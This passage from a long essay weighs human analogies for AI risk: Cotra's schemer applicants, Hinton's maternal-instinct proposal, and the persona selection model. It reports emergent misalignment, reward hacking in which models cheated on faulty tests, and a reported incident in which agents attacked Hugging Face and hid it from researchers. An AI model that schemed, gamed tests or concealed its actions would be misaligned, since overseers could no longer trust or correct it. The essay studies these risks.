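Matthew Gray replied to Cegłowski in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. His *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* says that an AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could hire someone online to put it there. With an internet connection, it could also trade shares, rent computers and employ staff. Hawking could barely move, but he could have asked one of his carers to pick up the cat. People are also easier than cats to influence with words, because they respond to reasons, wages and threats. People would not necessarily do whatever an AI asked, but the lack of a body would be less of an obstacle than Cegłowski suggests.

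Gray responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the cleverer and more adaptable side. For example, people once fought rats with clubs and cats, and later developed traps, poison and rat birth control.

The history of the emus fits this pattern better than Cegłowski's joke about them does. The campaign of 1932 involved only a few soldiers with two machine guns, and their commander reported killing 986 birds with 9,860 rounds. The army gave up, but farmers kept fighting the emus, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 government bounties for dead birds in six months of 1934. Emus are still common, and Australian law now protects them. People also decide where pet cats live, what they eat and whether they breed, even if an individual owner may fail to get a cat into its carrier.

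Some species are much harder to control. One of the magazine's readers named *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria, which people would gladly exterminate but haven't. Gray pointed to a genetic change that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who pass it on until there are too few females to sustain the population. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London wiped out caged populations of the species within a dozen generations with a different genetic change. In the wild, the mosquito has survived decades of insecticide because it breeds fast and lives in huge numbers over a vast area. Humans breed slowly and depend on farms, hospitals and power stations, so the mosquito's survival doesn't suggest that humans would be equally hard to defeat.

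Cegłowski has a good reply. He argues that the power to control emus does not belong to individual minds, and he thinks people who worry about AI overlook how far intelligence is spread across a whole civilization and its culture. In the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, the castaways include a brilliant professor but can't build a boat. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he says, they would need centuries to make microchips again. The emu hunters likewise relied on factories that made their rifles, a government that paid the bounty, and generations of chemists who had improved gunpowder, and a lone farmer with bare hands might not have caught any birds.

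This is a serious objection to the idea that a lone genius could think its way to world domination. It is weaker against an AI, which Gray notes could begin with everything humanity has learned, including the knowledge that Intel's designers would have to rebuild. The AI would not automatically inherit factories, money, legal authority or the habit of obedience that lets a minister give orders. It would have to earn these things, seize them or persuade people to hand them over. But institutions and accumulated knowledge also depend on intelligence, since emus could not have built a rifle factory in any number of generations.

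### Speed, copying and coordination

An AI could also have advantages that no brilliant acquaintance has, such as speed. Nerve signals travel at about 200 miles an hour, as another reader of The Argument pointed out, while electrical signals travel at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. If an AI could think 100 times as fast as a person, it could do a year's thinking in less than four days.

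Most projects also involve waiting, perhaps for concrete to set or a committee to meet. If thinking takes 80% of the time and waiting takes 20%, thinking 100 times as fast would make the whole project about 4.8 times as fast (1/(0.2 + 0.8/100)), and even instant thought could not make it more than five times as fast. Cegłowski similarly argued that an AI could learn about the world only as fast as things happen in it, and that the first one would have only humans to learn from.

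An AI system can avoid part of this delay by learning from many places at once. MIRI gives the example of a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, and so has 100,000 consultations in 20 years. Britain's National Health Service has about that many every 3.6 hours. A system that learned from one year of the service's data would therefore have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of a doctor's experience, although the records would leave out much of what a doctor notices in the room.

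Copying also makes it easy to expand a workforce. Gray suggests picturing a data centre as villages of Einsteins rather than one colossal Einstein. A new copy would need no recruitment or schooling, and whatever one copy learned could pass quickly to the rest. Human organizations spend years training people and still struggle to share knowledge between departments. But a million copies of one mind would share its blind spots, so they might be far less useful than a million different experts.

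In some fields AI already surpasses the cleverest colleague anyone has had. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result doesn't settle whether intelligence brings power, because a proof is correct whether or not anyone cooperates. The reader who brought up academics doubted that even a million Einsteins in a data centre would have more control over the world than the Trump administration. Governments command armies and civil services, and people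 obey officials because of the offices they hold, not because they are clever.

However, people might give an AI such a position, so it might not need to win one by being clever. Professors have little power partly because nobody asks them to run a power grid or a payroll. The Argument observes that companies want AI employees that can act independently in every role a person can fill. People already run AI-written code on their own computers without checking it. As managers hand over more of an organization's work to AI, professors' lack of power becomes weaker evidence about what the AI could do.

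## Experience of people as evidence that AI is dangerous

Giving an AI a manager's job is a kind of hiring, and people who fear AI draw on experience of hiring as much as Huang and LeCun do. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) asks readers to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a company worth $1 trillion. The child has no trusted adult to turn to, and must hire someone to run the company, invest the money and make a parent's decisions, such as choosing a school. The child can't see résumés or call former employers, so must rely on interviews and trials that an eight-year-old can think up.

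Cotra described three kinds of applicant. Saints want to look after the child. Sycophants do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Schemers want the company for their own purposes.

The child could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but can't tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. Choosing the applicant who makes the decisions the child would make is no better, because a company run on an eight-year-old's judgment would probably fail. Even a long trial with real control might not help, since a schemer would behave well until the job was permanent. By the time the child was old enough to see the mistake, the inheritance could be gone.

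In this comparison, the child stands for the people who train an AI, and the hiring for training, which repeatedly adjusts a model until it performs well. Cotra wrote that developers mostly judge a model by its behaviour, because they understand little of what happens inside it, and that a very capable model could see through their tests as easily as the adults see through the child's.

### How many schemers are in the queue

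If all three kinds of applicant do equally well in the child's tests, a good result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance of hiring a saint equals the share of saints among the applicants. The tests could also lower that chance. For example, saints might pass only half as often as the others because they tell the child things the child doesn't want to hear. The table uses invented figures.

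| Applicants | Chance of hiring a saint if all are equally likely to pass | Chance if saints are half as likely to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90 saints, 10 others | 90% | 82% |
| 10 saints, 90 others | 10% | 5% |

The child's bad test does some harm, but the mix of applicants matters far more, and Cotra did not say what the mix is, only that many people apply, for all sorts of reasons, because the child is so rich. Most readers will assume that most of the applicants are crooks, which is a sensible guess about people, since a fortune attracts crooks. But AI candidates are produced by training rather than drawn by a fortune, so the share of schemers among them depends on what training tends to produce, and experience of human fortune hunters is no guide to that.

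Cotra offered a separate reason for worry later in the essay. Suppose developers train a neural network to recognize an unfamiliar kind of object, and every example is both red and the same shape. A person would identify the object by its shape, but neural networks usually use the colour. Colour fits the examples just as well, so training does not correct this. Similarly, a model rewarded for designing useful drugs might come to care about understanding chemistry and physics, because early in training such understanding nearly always led to better drugs. If the model later worked out that it was in training, it might pretend to share its developers' aims so that they would not change its own.

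That is a cause people can investigate, but it doesn't provide a rate. Cotra reported that optimists expect training to most easily find something close to a saint, while pessimists expect it to find a schemer. She put significant weight on the pessimists' side, called her own view fairly unstable, and said that the analogy was imperfect and meant only to convey intuitions. It conveys them well, because anyone who understands the child's problem will see why a model's good test results might reveal little about its aims.

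Readers of the essay pointed out differences that could make AI either safer or more dangerous than the analogy suggests. One wrote that developers in effect raise the adults they hire, so they might notice a young schemer and change its upbringing. Another worried that even a saint, if its biology and culture were alien, could cause a catastrophe by slightly misunderstanding what the child needed.

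### The heir and the employer

Huang's story about his staff and Cotra's story about an eight-year-old employer both describe someone who employs more capable people. Huang's is reassuring and Cotra's is frightening because they chose different circumstances. Huang understands his business, can check an engineer's record, and can turn to the courts, while Cotra gave the child none of these advantages.

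*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a later essay on the blog that published Cotra's, describes some safeguards for the child. The child might limit the new chief executive's authority or knowledge. Or the applicants might criticize one another until the child could tell who was best by checking a few basic facts. Cotra's pessimists would reply that if most of the applicants were schemers, they might prefer to cooperate and share the company. So the hopeful version also depends on the mix of applicants.

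Huang's version seems more accurate for AI systems that people can still check, because developers know far more about their models than an eight-year-old knows about executives. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is consistent with this. Its author is "quite positive" about how well current models' aims match what people want, but remains very worried about future models.

A superintelligence would bring the situation closer to Cotra's version. The gap in ability would be wider than between any boss and engineer, the judges might not recognize good work, and no higher authority could reverse a bad appointment. The success of human employers is therefore weak evidence that people could tell a trustworthy superintelligence from one that was pretending. However, developers shape the motives of the system they train, which is a large difference from hiring but favours neither version.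 If they do it well, they can make a trustworthy system without having to find one, and if they do it badly, there may be no trustworthy system to choose.

### Mothers, babies and tiger cubs

Geoffrey Hinton's best-known comparison is between a mother and her baby, and his wording has varied. On BBC radio in December 2024, he said that there were very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and that a baby and its mother were "about the only example I know of". At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called it "the only model we have", according to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. In an interview excerpted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz answered "Zero" when Hinton asked how many cases he knew of in which a much less smart thing controls a much smarter one.

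Without the word "much", the claim is wrong, because Groves directed physicists who were better than he was at physics, and LeCun's political leaders direct cleverer advisers. Adding "much" excludes those cases, but it also excludes nearly all others, and the few that remain can't show how often control fails. If a baby counts as being in control, there are other examples too. A cat can get its owner out of bed at five in the morning to feed it, and the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, can make a dog bite.

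A baby controls its mother only in the loose sense that its crying gets it fed. It doesn't decide where the family lives, and its mother will strap it into a car seat however loudly it screams. She makes nearly all the decisions, and the baby is safe because she cares about it.

In 2024 Hinton used the example to show how rare such control is. By August 2025 he was using it to propose that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would still care about people after it had surpassed them. He told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months. He remained just as worried about the danger, and said at the same conference that any smart AI agent would quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He said that trying to keep such systems submissive would not work because they would find ways around it.

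Hinton told Zhao that evolution put enormous effort into maternal instincts, which implies that an AI would lack them unless someone built in a substitute. So he does not argue that AI will be kind because mothers are, and he admitted in Las Vegas that he didn't know how to build the substitute. The comparison to mothers gives engineers a goal, but it is not evidence that they will achieve it.

LeCun welcomed the proposal as "a simplified version" of his own, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He wants developers to build AI that can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within built-in limits that would work like instincts in animals. He considers empathy and submission to humans the two most important limits. Hinton agrees about empathy but had just rejected submission, and a mother who submitted to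 her baby would let it do dangerous things.

The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, an old friend of Hinton's, disagreed with him more directly. She told CNN that his framing was wrong and that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and she called for AI that preserves human agency. Fortune (2025) quotes Hinton as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." Li's objection is strong if he meant this literally, because babies have almost no say in their own lives. And unlike babies, who grow up and take charge of themselves, humans might never catch up with an AI. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred collaboration between humans and AI.

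Hinton has also said that people need AI mothers instead of AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist for assuming that care and self-sacrifice are feminine. Fathers and adoptive parents look after babies too, so the proposal would work as well with parents in place of mothers. Being unable to fire the AI is more troubling, because its parental instinct would have to be right from the start. Human parents are very reliable but not perfect. In the United States, roughly seven babies in every 100,000 die by homicide before their first birthday, often at the hands of a parent. A flaw in an AI that looked after everyone could harm everyone instead of a single family.

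Another difficulty is that the instinct might not last. In 2025 Hinton expected that most caring AI mothers would not want to remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). This is the same reasoning as Gandhi's refusal of the pill, but "most" allows for exceptions. By October 2026 Hinton was himself asking whether developers could make a protective disposition that would persist in a system able to rewrite its own code, according to a news agency report relayed in EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

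Hinton has also compared AI to a cute tiger cub, saying that people should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) opens with both the cub and the mother. People raise the tiger, whereas the AI mother raises people. Tigers grow up dangerous because their ancestors lived by hunting, and AI has no such ancestors. The cub is a fair warning that being harmless when young proves little about later behavior, but it is no better a forecast of what AI will do than Barnett's golden retriever.

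### Whether people are ruthless

Some people appeal to human nature in general. In 2026, after Byrnes argued that future AI would be ruthless by default, one reader found it strange that anyone needed to make the case. The reader asked whether optimists had "actually met people", or only their friends in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The reader considered those friends some of the sweetest people who have ever lived, but said most of history seemed full of ruthlessness.

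The remark about friends is a fair warning about selection effects, but history is a selected sample too. Another participant answered that if most people really are ruthless, laws and customs must restrain them remarkably well, and so might restrain AI too.

The reader replied that only about 10% of people are sociopaths, but that even the others are often ruthless when they have a lot of power and can get away with it. The 10% is probably too high. A 2021 review by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that about 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, a closely related category, or only 1.2% by the strictest standard test.

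Economists have measured, on a very small scale, what people do with unchecked power. In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a stranger who has no say. In 2011 Christoph Engel combined more than a hundred such experiments and found that players gave away 28% on average. The 36% who gave nothing can be cited as evidence that people are ruthless, or the majority who shared with someone who could neither reward nor punish them as evidence that people are decent. The stakes were low and the researchers could see the results, so the game can't show how the same people would behave if they commanded an army.

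Even an accurate figure for powerful people might not apply to AI. A commenter in the discussion about Byrnes points out that the most powerful rulers in history still had to worry about losing power and dying. If that fear caused much of their cruelty, an AI without it might be gentler. But an AI that expected people to switch it off could have a similar reason to act against them.

To show that AI will be ruthless, the reader needed a cause of ruthlessness that applies to AI. The reader offered one elsewhere in the same comment, suggesting that concern for others is a special property that someone has to design carefully. The strength of that argument does not depend on how ruthless people are.

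### Companies as a model for AI

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that fears of AI come from experience of companies. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang remarked that technology companies also try to grow without limit and crush every competitor. He suggested that when people in Silicon Valley try to imagine superintelligence, they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". He argued that Musk's AI and companies both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is a good one.

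This explains why some executives might find the strawberry story believable, but it doesn't show that the story is false, since people can fear a real danger for bad reasons. The explanation also doesn't fit everyone. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described single-minded machines without running technology companies, and Huang, who runs one of the largest, is not afraid.

Chiang's comparison between AI and companies can even be alarming. Companies build AI and train it to do work that customers will pay for, which might cause it to resemble them. The comparison can also be reassuring, because governments have broken up monopolies and banned child labour, and most companies obey the law most of the time. But the people in a company can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and an AI system might contain nobody who would do either.

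### Gorillas and colonizers

People worried about AI turn to biology and history when they have no relevant personal experience to cite. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell described the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only where humans let them. As with the orangutans, this didn't require anyone to hate gorillas.

Human control over gorillas shows that a cleverer species can gain control over a stronger one. However, gorillas did not design humans, test them or choose their motives, whereas people are trying to do all of these things with AI. More reassuringly, mountain gorillas had dwindled to a few hundred by the 1980s, but there are now more than a thousand because people decided to protect them. The gorillas had no say in their decline or recovery. Both depended on what humans wanted, so by this comparison, what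 happens to people would depend on what an AI wanted.

In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo used the conquistadors to argue that a small group with a modest technical lead can take over a large region. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. But tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought beside him, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war. The conquest is therefore poor evidence that cleverness alone defeats empires, though this is no reason to relax, since an AI could also look for human allies. Other expeditions failed, including Juan Ponce de León's attempt to found a colony in Florida in 1521, when the people living there drove him off and fatally wounded him. An estimate of how often such expeditions succeed would have to count the failures too.

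### From a possible disaster to a likely one

Alarming stories have an advantage over reassuring ones because a single case is enough to show that a danger is possible, such as Klaus Fuchs passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union or Pippin the Short deposing the king he served. That advantage disappears when someone claims that disaster is likely, which requires evidence of how often such cases happen or what causes them.

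Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Huang dismissed this figure as "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. That is a good argument about what to do if the figure is right, but it doesn't show that the figure is right. A bus company can calculate its crash rate from past journeys, but there has never been a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count. Huang is correct that no such count supports Hinton's 10%, but Huang's own estimate of 0% has the same problem.

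Hinton is more persuasive when he explains what would cause the harm. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which he imagined telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people. A really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. More intelligence would correct the misunderstanding, but it wouldn't make the system care about people. Hinton said that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they have, and that a far smarter one might often take control simply because that is how to get things done.

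Hinton also cited a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had instructions to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and according to Hinton they worked together and hid what they had done from the researchers. Like the example of one clever bully, one incident can't establish how often this happens. But it involves AI systems behaving badly, so it doesn't rely on an analogy with people, and researchers can give other agents similar tasks and count how many do the same.

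## Whether AI trained on human text resembles people

Human writing, unlike babies, gorillas or conquistadors, plays a large part in how AI systems come about. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of mostly human-written text, which could make the models resemble people in ways that matter. If so, experience of people is evidence about AI after all. In the earlier calculation, ρ stood for the correlation between humans and a new AI, and a high ρ made knowledge of people far more useful for forecasting.

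### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, gave the fullest statement of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They credit many earlier writers, including Byrnes. The "model" in the title is a theory about AI assistants, and it follows the two main stages of training.

In the first stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict how a text continues. Continuing the solution to a multiplication problem requires multiplying, and continuing a story requires keeping track of what the characters want. In a story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed after pre-training alone, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of Linda's hopes and David's ambition. The researchers call a character that a model has learned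 to simulate in this way a "persona". It may come from a real person, a novel or a film about robots.

A pre-trained model can already serve as a crude assistant. If a developer gives it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, it continues with what such an assistant would probably write. In the second stage, post-training, developers reinforce helpful and accurate responses and discourage harmful ones. According to the theory, post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from the many the model could already simulate, and the refined Assistant is still a character.

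Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet. It makes sense to discuss Hamlet's beliefs and goals even though he isn't real, and someone who understands them can guess how he would behave in a scene Shakespeare never wrote. Similarly, someone who understands the Assistant's character can often predict what it will do, whether or not the underlying model has anything like a psychology.

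The theory also has consequences for training. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep some instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to answer "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both answers protect the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues expect that rewarding it would make the Assistant more like a person who is willing to lie, much as a parent might worry about what a child learns from being praised for a fib. They therefore recommend "I can't say".

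### Evidence that the Assistant is a character

Some of the evidence comes from odd remarks by AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers seem to have little reason to train for such remarks, but one would expect them from a system that draws on human characters.

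The characters can also come from science fiction. Researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with the goal of making paperclips. Its post-training probably did not reward an interest in paperclips. The result suggests that stories about dangerous AI help shape a model's idea of an AI. It is not evidence that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers supplied that idea.

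Measurements inside the models are more persuasive than remarks. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being an assistant. When they pushed the activity the opposite way, models seemed to stop identifying themselves as AI. The direction existed before post-training, when it was associated with helpful, professional human characters, so post-training seems to have made use of it. The evidence may still make the theory look stronger than it is, as its proposers acknowledge, because the parts of a model that researchers can interpret may be mostly those that came from human text.

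Other behaviour looks less human. Models that can do advanced mathematics have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed that 3 + 5 = 8, denied it and confirmed it again in a single response. The researchers compare such cases to a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C and gives the mistake to a character who ought to know better. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can be explained as a poor portrayal of a character. The theory needs predictions that could fail, and the best ones concern what happens when someone trains a model to do one bad thing.

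### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a narrow task. The training examples were 6,000 requests for computer code, each with a response that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. It also advocated enslaving humans. The training examples mentioned none of this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

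A person who slips a flaw into a customer's program without mentioning it may be malicious. According to the persona theory, training a model to do this therefore strengthens whatever represents malice in the Assistant, which would explain why the model also responds maliciously in conversations about dinner parties and politics.

Other teams have found the same effect with bad advice instead of bad code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the type of advice. In models trained on good advice on the same subjects, the figure never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

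A control experiment supports the explanation. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The broad misalignment vanished, as it did with secure code (*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes both results). Since the insecure code was the same, it can't have caused the effect alone. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever writes it. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play.

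Later work found some misalignment in the control as well. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when they wrapped the same questions in phrases about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without those phrases. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. Training on bad behaviour that comes with a good excuse may therefore give some models a second character that appears only in settings like the ones where they learned it.

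Researchers have also looked for the bad character inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice. The researchers found a pattern they named the "toxic persona", which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated similar patterns and found stories about villains and domination. In one model, strengthening a single pattern made 62% of answers misaligned, far more than the bad advice had.

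All this is good evidence that traits cluster in language models roughly as they do in human writing, but human writing does not always match how people are. Measured links between people's bad traits are much looser than the links in fiction, where a man who poisons a well is usually also cruel to his dog. Klaus Fuchs, for example, gave away the design of the atomic bomb and was by most accounts a gentle colleague who babysat for his friends. Film villains may therefore be a better guide to how a language model will behave than bad people one has worked with.

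These experiments also don't show that the Assistant is kind. If one bad trait brings others with it, one good trait may too, but this clustering doesn't determine which traits a company's training will select. Developers should find the results worrying if their training accidentally rewards cheating and reassuring if it reliably rewards honesty.

### Where the persona explanation struggles

Vetter and colleagues then trained models on the human-written pages about villains they had found. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on the same content did after a language model had turned it into questions and answers. One explanation is that answers in the Assistant's own voice are evidence about the Assistant's character in a way that stories about villains are not. The phrasing of machine-written text may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate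 the two.

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model read many statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although nobody had trained it on examples of doing so. They conclude that just telling a model about the Assistant can shape the Assistant's character. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use this effect as a safeguard. They gave a Llama model 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so the model had to cheat to score well, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse in other ways. One scenario used to measure this gave a model the chance to frame a human colleague for breaking the law. Adding a note to the instructions that cheating was acceptable here prevented the cheating from spreading to other bad behavior.

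Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same lesson in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents in which cheating of this kind helps developers find weaknesses. The model seemed to learn the lesson, describing such cheating favourably and keeping that view under hostile questioning. But after it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The method did not break the existing link between cheating and malice, and may have strengthened it, though it did link cheating to an ethical stance with which it had no previous connection.

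The clustering of traits holds up fairly well in this test, but the idea that developers can rewrite a character by describing it does not. The result is also a reason for caution about interviews, because what an assistant says it believes about its own conduct can be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

Even a perfect understanding of the Assistant might leave out something else in the system. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is, and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the language model is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that has become a popular image of AI. It has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the language model is like an operating system. It runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own.

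In an intermediate case, a system rewarded for keeping users engaged might acquire a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character holds a given user's attention. Each character could be sincere and have no wish to keep anyone talking, and the system as a whole would still pursue engagement. Knowing that the Assistant is honest would not help a user notice this.

One experiment hints that a model's preferences may extend beyond the Assistant character. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a user's message rather than write the Assistant's reply. The user was about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a maths problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the model usually favoured the task that the Assistant prefers,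 while its pre-trained version was typically close to 50% on each. The language model itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything it writes, and the researchers don't think the result settles which. The preference here was a decent one, but a bad one could presumably leak in the same way.

### Learning from people and learning from results

Byrnes accepts that today's language models have picked up a good deal of human restraint, but he doubts that it will last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (Byrnes, 2026), he begins by observing that an AI able to build companies or found new sciences could not do so by acting at random. Something must explain how it finds actions that work, and he thinks there are only two realistic explanations.

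Imitative learning trains a system to reproduce what humans say or do. Such a system does what a skilled person would do, and since most skilled people are not ruthless, it isn't either. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of its actions, so the system searches for whatever actions bring about a desired result. Byrnes thinks this search makes a system ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" turns into a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

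Byrnes believes that language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation, and that imitation cannot produce a superintelligence. He imagines millions of AI systems sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans, with nobody to give them the answers, went from stone tools to modern industry. To do the same, the systems would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and they would need some test of success to separate good ideas from bad ones, or errors would pile up. The longer they learned from that test, the less they would keep of what they took from human text. Byrnes concludes that either language models will never become superintelligent and some other design will, or developers will change them until they learn mainly from results. He expects the resulting AI to be ruthless in both cases.

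Byrnes appeals to engineers who built such systems before language models became dominant as evidence that learning from results has this effect. He says they will report from "lived experience" that the algorithms are ruthless by default, when they work at all. A well-known case is a boat-racing program that OpenAI described in 2016. It could score points by hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

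This is also an argument from acquaintance, but with algorithms instead of colleagues. Its great advantage over stories about colleagues is that it concerns AI systems that learn the way Byrnes expects future ones to learn. It also has familiar weaknesses. Engineers tell each other about the boat that went in circles, not the one that finished the race. And "ruthless" is a poor description of a program that knows only a racecourse, because it has never had people to consider. The engineers' experience is strong evidence that systems that learn from results find loopholes, but weaker evidence that a system that began with human text would stop caring about people once it also learned from results.

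Experiments on language models are more direct evidence on that, and they support only part of the argument. By the end of training, the models that Jose and Stastny rewarded for passing tests cheated nearly every time, and they had become worse in other respects. But adding a few words of context stopped the cheating from making them worse in those other respects, which would be odd if learning from results simply removed everything human. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and in its written reasoning it sometimes took on a role such as a "bad boy" persona, which suggests that reinforcement had moved it from a good human character to a bad one. Both experiments involved far less learning than Byrnes's box.

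The simplest of several objections from readers was that people learn from results too, and built a civilization that way, without most of them becoming ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social drives, such as the approval reward he has described elsewhere, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the equivalent. His answer is fair, but he concedes by it that learning from results is compatible with decency. It is still disputed whether developers will manage to combine the two in an AI, and whether starting from human text would help them.

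Another reader proposed continuing to train the system's character for as long as it learns. If each round of learning replaces 1% of whatever shapes the system's behaviour, and none of the new material is about character, only about 5% of the original influence remains after 300 rounds (0.99^300). If a tenth of the new material in every round is about character, the share devoted to character never falls below a tenth. That may not be enough to restrain the rest, and Byrnes suspects that the system would learn to look good during the character training.

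In a third objection, a reader argued that pretending to care about his friends while exploiting them would fail badly in the long run, because people are good at reading one another. He thought overseers could read an AI even better, by inspecting its internal activity and testing it in invented situations. Byrnes replied that keeping up two stories is emotionally tiring for decent people but would not be for a sociopath. He added that a clever enough AI could work out what its overseers were looking for.

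Several readers doubted that there are only two candidates. Byrnes replied that he would probably have heard of a third, which is a weak argument about systems that nobody has invented yet. One of these readers also questioned his claim that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training, so older studies that support the claim may be out of date. Byrnes told another reader that using more computing power for reinforcement learning doesn't mean that it outweighs the influence of human text. But if reinforcement learning supplies a large part of today's abilities, then language models have already changed partly in the way he described, and their current behaviour is a partial test of his prediction.

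### Whether strange motives would be catastrophic

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to give good results during training, and that a superintelligence acting on those drives would destroy everything people value. Carlsmith, who wrote his reply shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, thinks strange drives are quite likely but catastrophe is much less certain.

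He first questions how strange the drives would be. Evolution could not make early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text before developers begin shaping their behaviour, so later training can build on these human concepts. He acknowledges that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but understanding it makes caring about it more likely.

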